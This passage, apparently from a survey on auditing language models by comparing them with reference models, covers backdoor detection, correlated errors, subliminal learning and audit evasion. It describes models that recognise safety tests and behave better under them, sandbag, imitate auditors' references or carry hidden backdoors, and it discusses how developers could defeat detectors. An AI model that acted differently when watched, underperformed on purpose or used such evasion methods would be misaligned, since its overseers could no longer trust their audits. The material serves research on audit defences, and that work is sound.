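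The comparison covered eight systems, including two pairs that share an underlying model. One pair was DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and the same model hosted by Amazon. The second pair was the Meta AI chatbot and Llama 4 Maverick, the open model in the family that Meta AI is based on. The other four systems were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large and Mistral Large. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States and 50 about Meta.

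An embedding model turned each answer into a vector. A model's *deviation score* is the mean cosine distance between its answer to a question and the other seven models' answers, averaged over the questions. Dividing this score by the mean distance among the other seven models gives Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score, which is in the fifth column below. The p-values come from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's test.

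| Questions | Model | Distance to the others | Distance among the others | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2.47 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| China | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.0286 | 0.0318 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Meta | Meta AI | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 1.91 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0303 | 0.0344 | 0.88 | 0.994 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
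| United States | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0327 | 0.0268 | 1.22 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| United States | Meta AI | 0.0330 | 0.0267 | 1.24 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Embedding distances show that answers differ but not how, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum also had two language models rate every answer on a scale from neutral to outright censorship. On the ten-point version, DeepSeek's own service scored 6 or 7 points above the other models on China, depending on the judge, and Meta AI scored 2.5 to 2.75 points above them on Meta. The judges agreed on which systems stood out, though they often disagreed about individual answers. On the three finer scales, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

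The most useful result came from comparing different deployments of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 deviated on China only when DeepSeek hosted it, and Meta's model deviated on Meta only when it ran as Meta's chatbot. A crosscoder trained on the downloadable weights can't detect a filter or an instruction that a company adds to its own service, so auditors who want to know what the public gets have to test the service too.

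To test how the score changes with the amount of DeepSeek output in the training data, Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from DeepSeek's service and Claude, with DeepSeek's share set at 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The deviation on China questions rose with that share and was detectable after a single pass through the data. However, they did not train a version on Claude's answers alone, which would have shown how much deviation fine-tuning causes by itself.

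### What the tiny p-values mean

The test that gave DeepSeek-R1 a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ treats the questions as the sample, not the models, so the result doesn't show that a model like DeepSeek-R1 is extremely rare. It shows that DeepSeek-R1 would very probably still be further from these seven references if Arbabi and Kerschbaum had drawn other questions of the same kind. If DeepSeek-R1 were instead ranked against the seven references, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8, or 0.125.

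Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ on the American questions, but its answers are only 22 percent further from the other models' answers than those are from each other. Neither judge found anything unusual in its answers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute such cases to differences in style and recommend the embedding score only as a first screening.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum found this with a check they call *permuting the target*, in which each of the eight models is the target in turn and the other seven are the references. On the China questions, only DeepSeek's own service deviated significantly, and on the Meta questions only Meta AI did. If several references had also stood out, the group would have been too mixed to support many conclusions about the target. They suggest that auditors run this check on any set of references before using it. The check can't reveal a bias that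 all the references share, and most of these references were Western.

The permutations also allow a fairer estimate of the strength of the evidence. Arbabi and Kerschbaum chose DeepSeek-R1 and Meta AI in advance, because of press reports, and each ranked first of eight models on its own topic. If every model were equally likely to rank first and the two topics were independent, both predictions would have a one in 64 chance of being right. That is respectable evidence, especially with the judges' ratings, but much weaker than a chance of one in 10²⁸ would be.

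The method can only confirm existing suspicions, because someone has to pick the topic and the judges' scale describes the behavior to look for. An auditor could use it to check a lead from a crosscoder.

### Developers comparing their own models

Developers have their models' earlier checkpoints, which outside auditors mostly lack. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. They compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples they had chosen, and found features for personas, including a "toxic" persona that nobody had planted. Steering with the toxic persona feature could increase or reduce the misbehavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite this research as a success of model diffing.

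Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, gives the most detailed account of diffing before a release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint, confirmed that it worked on others, and ranked features by how much their average activity rose between an early stage of post-training and the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten features that rose most concerned fake or fictional content. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose most on two of the four tests, and one for machine-generated text rose most on a third. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary pre-training documents.

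This finding suggested that the model had increasingly come to see the tests as artificial. On one test, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated them. Logit diff amplification against the older Claude Sonnet 4 supported the same interpretation, since the amplified model said more often and earlier in its answers that it was being tested. The amplified model was also blunter, probably because training had reduced flattery.

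When Anthropic suppressed directions related to awareness of being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some scenarios, mostly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains part, but not all, of the new model's better scores on some tests.

This comparison had the clearest practical use of any in this section because it changed how much trust to place in the safety tests. The model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested, so the finding did not rest on the comparison alone. A dictionary trained on one checkpoint can show that a feature it contains has become more active, but it may have no feature for something the model learned after that checkpoint. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but cautions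 that this does not rule deception out.

The comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to interpret. Anthropic inspected the ten fastest-rising features by hand and found that one for "narrative storytelling prose" ranked second on two of the tests for misbehavior and eighth on another. The model might have started treating the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic calls the significance unclear. Anthropic also monitored features for evaluation awareness separately during training and saw no substantial rise.

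Better tools for reading activations may help. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors used at the company. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

In 2026, Anthropic continued to compare new models with older ones, and the summaries of its system cards rely mostly on comparisons of behavior. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools, and reported that the model misbehaved about as rarely as Claude Opus 4.5. Compared with earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often that it was being tested, and its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen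 only modest effects of this on the model's behavior.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, as a reference model in its safety argument. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This saves a good deal of work, but any problem that the assessment of Fable 5 missed could also go unnoticed in Opus 5.

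## Flaws that the whole reference population shares

Premise 2 of the argument for auditing by comparison is that the reference models lack any harmful addition present in the target. This is plausible for a backdoor that someone trained into one model, but much less so for anything the target learned from sources that other developers also use, such as the public web or another company's chatbot.

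### Twelve references and one flaw

The anomaly score, which divides the target's mean distance to the references by the mean distance among the references, shows what happens when this premise fails. Suppose an auditor has 12 references, and a flaw noticeably changes a model's answers. Two models are 0.3 apart if both have the flaw or neither does, and 0.6 apart if only one does.

| Target | References with the flaw | Target's mean distance | Mean distance among references | Score |
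|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0 of 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Flawed | 1 of 12 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| Flawed | 6 of 12 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Flawed | 12 of 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Clean | 12 of 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |

The score picks out whichever model is in the minority. If every reference has the same flaw, a target that shares it looks normal, while a clean target looks as strange as a flawed one would among clean references. When half of the references have the flaw, clean and flawed targets both score 0.97. An auditor who looked at the individual distances instead of their average could see that the references fall into two groups, but not which group has the flaw.

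A single flawed reference can hide the target if the auditor flags only models that score higher than every reference. In the second row, the flawed reference is 0.6 from the other eleven, which are 0.3 from each other. It therefore scores 2.0, while the target scores only 1.64.

The clean target's score of 2.0 is a false alarm, but it can lead an auditor to the flaw that the target lacks and the twelve other models share. If every model had the flaw, the comparison would give no sign of it.

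### Independent programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This is meant to improve reliability, but the gain depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

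The programs were very reliable: in a million random tests, six never failed and the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

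*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough to test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

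Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the others could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members were wrong each time. Voting corrected errors unique to one program much better than errors that several shared. Comparing models should likewise catch one model's unusual flaws much better than flaws that most of them share.

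### Language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60 percent among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent by chance, and 42 percent among 349 models on another, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

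Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right on 84 percent. The best single model did better than the majority answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, depending on the dataset.

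Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is tempting, or the answer key itself is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the same "mistake". But difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the agreement. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open models were right 66 percent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item left the average correlation among six leading models almost unchanged.

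Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The three leading models are therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated models could not raise this above $1/0.56$, or about 1.8. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate is known, so it is only a rough guide for an audit. But it suggests that 12 reference models from leading companies may provide far less evidence than 12 independent models would.

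Shared errors also produce the result in the last row of the table above in practice. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because they shared many of the key's mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

None of these studies measured hidden objectives or backdoors. They are good evidence that models from different companies are a poor check on each other's factual errors and judgments, but they are weaker evidence about other harmful behavior.

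### How models come to share a flaw

The simplest cause of these flaws is shared training data. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, companies train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and evaluate their models with the same tests. A falsehood that many websites repeat can reach every model without any company copying another. Sharing a base model has a stronger effect. On the first leaderboard, a Llama model that processes images and a related text-only model chose the same wrong answer in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

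Another cause is *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation spread the behaviors that Engels and Nanda traced from Gemini to its teacher model. It is so common that *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls model lineages "heavily entangled". Outsiders often can't tell which models are connected this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of cases, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. An auditor going by company names would have counted them as separate references.

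Similar post-training could also make models alike, but there is little direct evidence that it does. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. A company's post-training is much longer and more varied, so this result doesn't settle the question.

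A model can even acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model passed its preference for one animal to a student through text that did not explicitly mention the animal. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on almost anything moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the one in which the teacher's weights moved.

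Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They trained small Pythia students on number sequences from a teacher biased toward an animal, and trained control models on numbers from an unbiased teacher. They then counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal.

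| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower shares were well above chance, so a common origin strengthens the effect but is not necessary. A common origin mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a kind of training that companies increasingly use. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same origin had no consistent advantage.

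*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can spread in the same way as harmless animal preferences. A Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 to 60 percent after it learned from a teacher trained on that task. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, learned nothing from the teacher's answers, although training it directly on the task worked well.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. The paper attributes the effect to fine-tuning with small adapters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it while training all of a model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when models share a base model,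 with decent evidence that it can also pass between models that don't.

A reference model may have an unwanted behavior even if an auditor searches its training data and finds no sign of that behavior. The risk is greatest when the reference learned from a model built on the same base model as the target.

### Who audits the reference?

A reference model may share the target's flaw, so it needs an audit too. Comparing it with more models doesn't solve the problem, because they may also have the flaw.

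Knight and Leveson had this problem in their experiment. They decided whether a program had failed by comparing its output with that of a twenty-eighth program. Earlier researchers had run that program on several million test cases, and reviewers had gone through its code. Even so, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 programs might contain the same fault, though they thought it very unlikely. Such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion that programs fail together. But in a safety audit, an unnoticed common fault makes the target look safer than it is.

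To find a reference that shares fewer of the target's flaws, an auditor can look earlier in the target's own training. A network with random weights has learned nothing harmful or useful, so everything the target knows would count as a difference, and the auditor would be back to inspecting the whole model. A checkpoint from partway through pre-training is a compromise. The earlier it is, the fewer flaws it can share with the target, but the more harmless differences the auditor has to review.

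In principle, a developer could avoid this trade-off by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it, from the random initial weights to the finished model, since every learned flaw would appear as a change somewhere. But if an unwanted behavior grew steadily from 0 to 10 percent of answers over 50 checkpoints, each step would add only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be less than chance variation.

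The choice of references can also decide the verdict when the disagreement is political. Against Arbabi and Kerschbaum's mostly Western references, DeepSeek's own service had an anomaly score of 2.47 on topics sensitive in China. The researchers note that Eastern references could give a different result. If seven Chinese services answered as DeepSeek's does and were as similar to each other as the original references were, a typical Western model compared with them would also score about 2.47, and the audit would report it as the anomaly. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. Rating each answer for censorship would help to tell the two situations apart, although this study used American models to do the rating.

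Arbabi and Kerschbaum also assume that their models are independent, but the reference models for the Meta AI chatbot included Llama 4 Maverick, a related model. This did little harm because only the chatbot stood out, but a bias in both models' weights would have been harder to detect.

### References that fail differently

One reply to these problems is that a reference only has to lack the target's particular flaw, even if it has others. If models acquire flaws independently, a few imperfect references will probably include one without it. For example, if 30 percent of models have the flaw, the chance that three references all have it is $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent.

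A common cause makes it much more likely that the references share the target's flaw. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that something in the public training data gives every model the flaw. Otherwise, each model has a 12.5 percent chance of acquiring it independently, so the overall rate is still 30 percent. A flawed target now shares the flaw with all three references 67 percent of the time, and with twelve references the figure is still 67 percent. The flaw's correlation between models is 0.58, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for the errors of the three leading judges.

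The auditor therefore needs reference models that make different errors, and choosing models from different developers does not reliably provide them. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models all from Google. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

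Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak models make many mistakes of their own, so a strong target would differ from them in many harmless ways. In the sandbagging game, the auditors got little help from their weaker reference model.

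Before choosing reference models, auditors can measure how similar the candidates' errors are. This requires questions with known answers, so it can't show whether the models share a behavior that nobody has tested. Even a diverse population will share whatever models learn from material found in nearly all training data.

### Testing for common ancestry

An auditor can also test whether two models are related, since published descriptions are sometimes wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some of the PolyPythia models released as having different initial weights had started from the same ones.

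*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights by comparing the order of their hidden units. Reordering the units would not change what a network computes, so their order is arbitrary and comes from the random initial weights. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, which an independently initialized model would not share. The test pairs each unit with its best match in the other model and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order.

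Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, even though one model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens after it was derived from its parent. Someone could defeat this version of the test by shuffling a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a second version that realigns the units first. It can identify which layers of one model came from another.

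In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove the structure that all trained networks of this kind share and compare what is left. Their score separated descendants from unrelated models without error in two sets of small networks. They call two models related if the pair's score exceeds the highest score found between independently trained models, so the test needs its own reference population.

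Both methods are designed to count a student trained from new random weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it copies the teacher's answers perfectly. An auditor who gets an "unrelated" result can rule out inherited weights, but not a flaw that came from the same data or teacher.

Tests for other links, or for models whose weights are secret, need different information, which an auditor may not have:

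- *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models give the same next token more often than unrelated control models do. The auditor has to know that the controls really are unrelated.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order in which a developer's model saw its training data, which the developer may not want to disclose.
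- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* can identify a model's teacher among several candidates if the auditor has an earlier checkpoint from the same lineage. Without that checkpoint, the task is very hard.

### Tests that need no reference

The remaining reply is to combine comparison with tests that have a fixed standard, as the studies of correlated errors did. Comparing the 15 models' answers on Colombian law with each other would have shown only that the models often agreed. Checking the answers against an answer key showed that they were often wrong together. Similarly, a test of whether a model helps with a dangerous request gives the same result no matter how many other models would help.

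Such tests can expose a flaw that every model has, but only if someone thinks to look for it and the standard is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly points out that groups of models used to test software, however large, check it against a specification that they did not write and cannot question.

An auditor could also read a random sample of the shared features instead of treating all of them as normal. If none of 300 sampled features is harmful, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the shared features are. A sample of that size would detect a widespread problem, but if just one of 100,000 shared features is harmful, the sample has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

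## When the developer of the target model expects the comparison

The comparison can miss a flaw by accident if the reference models share it, but a developer who expects an audit could also hide a flaw on purpose, by training the target to resemble the reference models wherever the auditor will look. Detectors have lost accuracy when researchers trained models to evade them. A method's success rate on models that nobody prepared for an audit is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model that a developer has prepared.

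### What each side knows

How much a normal-looking result is worth depends on what the developer knew while training the target:

| What the developer knew | What a normal result could mean |
|---|---|
| Only that an audit would happen | The target is normal, or the method misses its flaw |
| The reference models | The developer matched the target to them |
| The detector and its threshold | The developer kept training until the target passed |
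| The test inputs | The target is normal on those inputs |

The auditor may have the base model and the training data, or only the finished model. Either way, the auditor also needs to know whether the public gets the same model that the developer submitted.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies fairness audits of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a post. The auditor checks whether the system's answers are fair and whether they could plausibly come from an honest system. To judge plausibility, the auditor might use public models built for the same task, which amount to a reference population. The paper proves that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find a model that is both plausible and fair, show it to the auditor and keep using an unfair one. The proof assumes only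 that a plausible and fair model exists, since otherwise the auditor would know the answer without an audit.

The theorem is almost trivial, but it applies to any set of reference models that the developer knows. If the auditor can confirm that the submitted model is the one in use, the developer can't substitute a different model for the audit and has to hide the behavior inside a single model.

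*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves another limit on audits that rely on a system's answers. If the system is flexible enough, or the auditor has no useful expectations about it, no strategy for choosing questions beats choosing them at random. The paper concludes that regulators need more access than the ability to ask questions.

### Evasion and ordinary training pressure

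A developer can also hide a flaw by accident. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs the auditor's tool on each, and releases one that passes. If all ten have the same flaw, and the tool has an independent 80 percent chance of catching it each time, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one version will pass. The developer would then release a model whose flaw the tool misses.

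An honest developer in this position can show the auditor the nine other versions and their test results, which would reveal the problem, but a developer trying to evade the audit would withhold or falsify those records. Outsiders often can't tell which kind they are dealing with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. That difference alone doesn't show that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

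Some tests include limited concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models not to confess when asked, but that training was not designed to hide anything from a comparison of activations or weights.

### Picking out the compromised twin

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues set up the comparison as a game. A red team trained two similar models, one clean and one with a hidden flaw, and a blue team had to pick the compromised one. The blue team started with little or no information about the flaw and could use hints from the red team.

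The first round used small image classifiers that sort photos into ten classes. In each pair, one model had learned to classify any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. On ordinary images, the twins' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Guessing would pick the right twin half the time.

| Method | Correct without a hint | Correct when told that trucks were overrepresented |
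|---|---|---|
| Small calculated changes to images | 82% | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73% (11 of 15) | Not reported |
| Crosscoder | 60% (9 of 15) | Not reported |
| Random noise added to images | 58% | 54% |
| Steering vectors | 43% | Not reported |

The best method measured how easily a tiny change to an image could push each model towards a chosen class. The compromised twin was usually easier to push, and always was when the blue team tested only trucks. A different hint, about the colors in the training data, did not improve the method's accuracy. The method never revealed the triangle, so the auditors knew which model to reject without knowing what was wrong with it.

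The crosscoder result is close to chance, since guessing would get at least 9 of 15 pairs right 30 percent of the time. It also relied partly on a hint, because the clearest sign was how the exclusive features affected the score for trucks. The crosscoder had learned something about the backdoor, though. When the blue team ran triggered images through one pair, the feature that responded most had a much larger decoder norm in the compromised model. Without those images, the team had no reliable way to find such features.

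The two least accurate methods, random noise and steering vectors, were also the ones that compared each twin with a third model that the blue team had trained on clean data. Chance differences between training runs may have been as large as the backdoor's effect, in which case a single clean reference would not help much.

The blue team had more trouble with language models whose weights it could inspect:

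| Hidden flaw | What helped | What the crosscoder found |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that incurable diseases are curable | A hint to ask for stories about cancer, which the compromised model tended to end happily | One feature with several meanings |
| Promotes Tide detergent | Prompts about the relevant context, which led the model to invent companies with "Tide" in their names | Nothing clear |
| Has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | A strong hint, followed by a comparison of how well the twins predicted book titles | Weak evidence |

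In the medical round, the blue team could also tell the twins apart because only one contained a LoRA adapter, but this was an accident of the setup and didn't reveal the false medical claims. The team did better with a model whose prompt contained hidden instructions and fake personal data. Without any hints, the team got the model to reveal both by questioning it rather than comparing it with its twin.

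The 100 percent score on image classifiers probably won't carry over to language models. An auditor can check each of a classifier's ten classes for signs of tampering, but can't list everything a language model might do wrong. Tiny changes to pixels also have no exact equivalent in text, which consists of separate tokens. Balappanawar and colleagues found few ways to transfer their image methods to language models, and consider this an important result.

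The game was also easier than an audit in one respect, because the blue team knew that exactly one twin was compromised, so the game didn't measure how often the methods would flag a clean model as compromised. The teams also lacked the time and computing power to play repeated rounds in which each adapted fully to the other. The study therefore mostly tests poorly informed auditors rather than well-informed developers.

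### A vote of learned alternatives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what a defender can achieve in principle against an attacker who knows the defender's method. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
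3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function it receives. The random trigger makes defense possible, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

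If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender can do well if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

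The defender wins by learning alternatives to the function it received. It collects that function's outputs on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions differ from the received function's output.

Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker has changed one answer in a million. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender learns each alternative from a sample of about 200,000 answers. Each sample has at most about a 20 percent chance of containing a changed answer, so most alternatives learn only from the original's behavior. Each of these is wrong on a random input at most 0.5 percent of the time. With enough alternatives voting, the defender wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time. If the attacker had instead changed one answer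 in a thousand, the defender could use only about 200 answers per alternative, which is too few to learn from, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The learned alternatives are in effect a reference population that the defender makes from the target itself. Reese and colleagues report that a related method was one of the most successful in the TrojAI program for auditing a model with little other data. The method was to train several student models to imitate the audited model, then test statistically for discrepancies between it and its students.

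However, the voting procedure in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. But for programs that a computer can run efficiently in general (polynomial-size circuits), they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

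The defender does not always need learning to detect a backdoor, though. A decision tree answers by following a branching series of questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the path to the answer, and an unusually long path suggests a backdoor. This takes no longer than running the tree once, but nobody has a comparable test for large neural networks.

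These results have limited implications for an audit before release, because the defender in the game receives the suspicious input, while an auditor normally has to find it. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test of the model alone will detect. Clean reference models would not help against such a backdoor, because any efficient comparison with them would itself be such a test.

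The second difference concerns flaws that nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it notices signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since ordinary training doesn't have to produce behavior that works for a randomly chosen trigger. Defenses based on learning are also less convincing here, because the alternative models could become deceptive in the same way as the target.

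### Private references and secret detectors

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem is a strong argument for keeping references private. Taylor and colleagues' game also gives a practical reason, since one of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the auditors' only reference.

Keeping the reference private does not guarantee that the auditor will detect manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also analyze an auditor who has a private set of labeled examples and accuses the company of manipulation if its answers differ too much from the labels. If the labels look fair by the auditor's measure, the company can make its answers look fair too while staying within the permitted distance, and the auditor never catches it. The chance of detection rises as the labels look less fair by that measure. A private reference can also be compromised, or share the target's flaw.

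The defense with the best experimental evidence is keeping part of the detector secret. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on about 4,000 small models, some clean and some backdoored. Its average AUROC was 0.97, and it scored 0.93 or higher on two kinds of attack absent from its training population. But an attacker who knew the detector completely could always evade it. Xu and colleagues then randomized part of the detector and kept that part secret. Against an attacker who knew everything else, the AUROC averaged 0.89 over nine tests, with a range of 0.76 to 0.97. They simulated only one kind of informed attacker, so a better-prepared one might evade the detector more often.

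An auditor can also hide the test inputs from the developer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes doing this with cryptography, so that the audit depends less on a private reference. An outside auditor who can't afford to train private models can instead draw references at random from many public models after the developer has submitted the target. The developer could still prepare for the whole pool, but that is harder than preparing for one known model.

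### Several unlike detectors

If a developer has prepared for one detector, another that relies on different evidence may still catch the flaw. For example, an auditor could compare both weights and output probabilities. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Combined detectors did better on the main test models, but their performance varied on a further set of held-out models.

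Reese and colleagues support the idea with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that if each voter is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. They expect that with enough detectors, the probability of finding backdoors would approach one. This seems too optimistic, because the theorem also assumes that voters err independently, and a developer who prepares for all the detectors can make them fail together.

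### Checkpoints taken during training

Checkpoints could reveal when a behavior appeared, and a developer hiding a behavior would have to make the whole sequence look normal, not just the final model. The early warnings that Goodfire got from a partly trained model are encouraging, but nobody in that experiment was trying to hide anything. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might expose a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their cryptographic construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily find the trigger.

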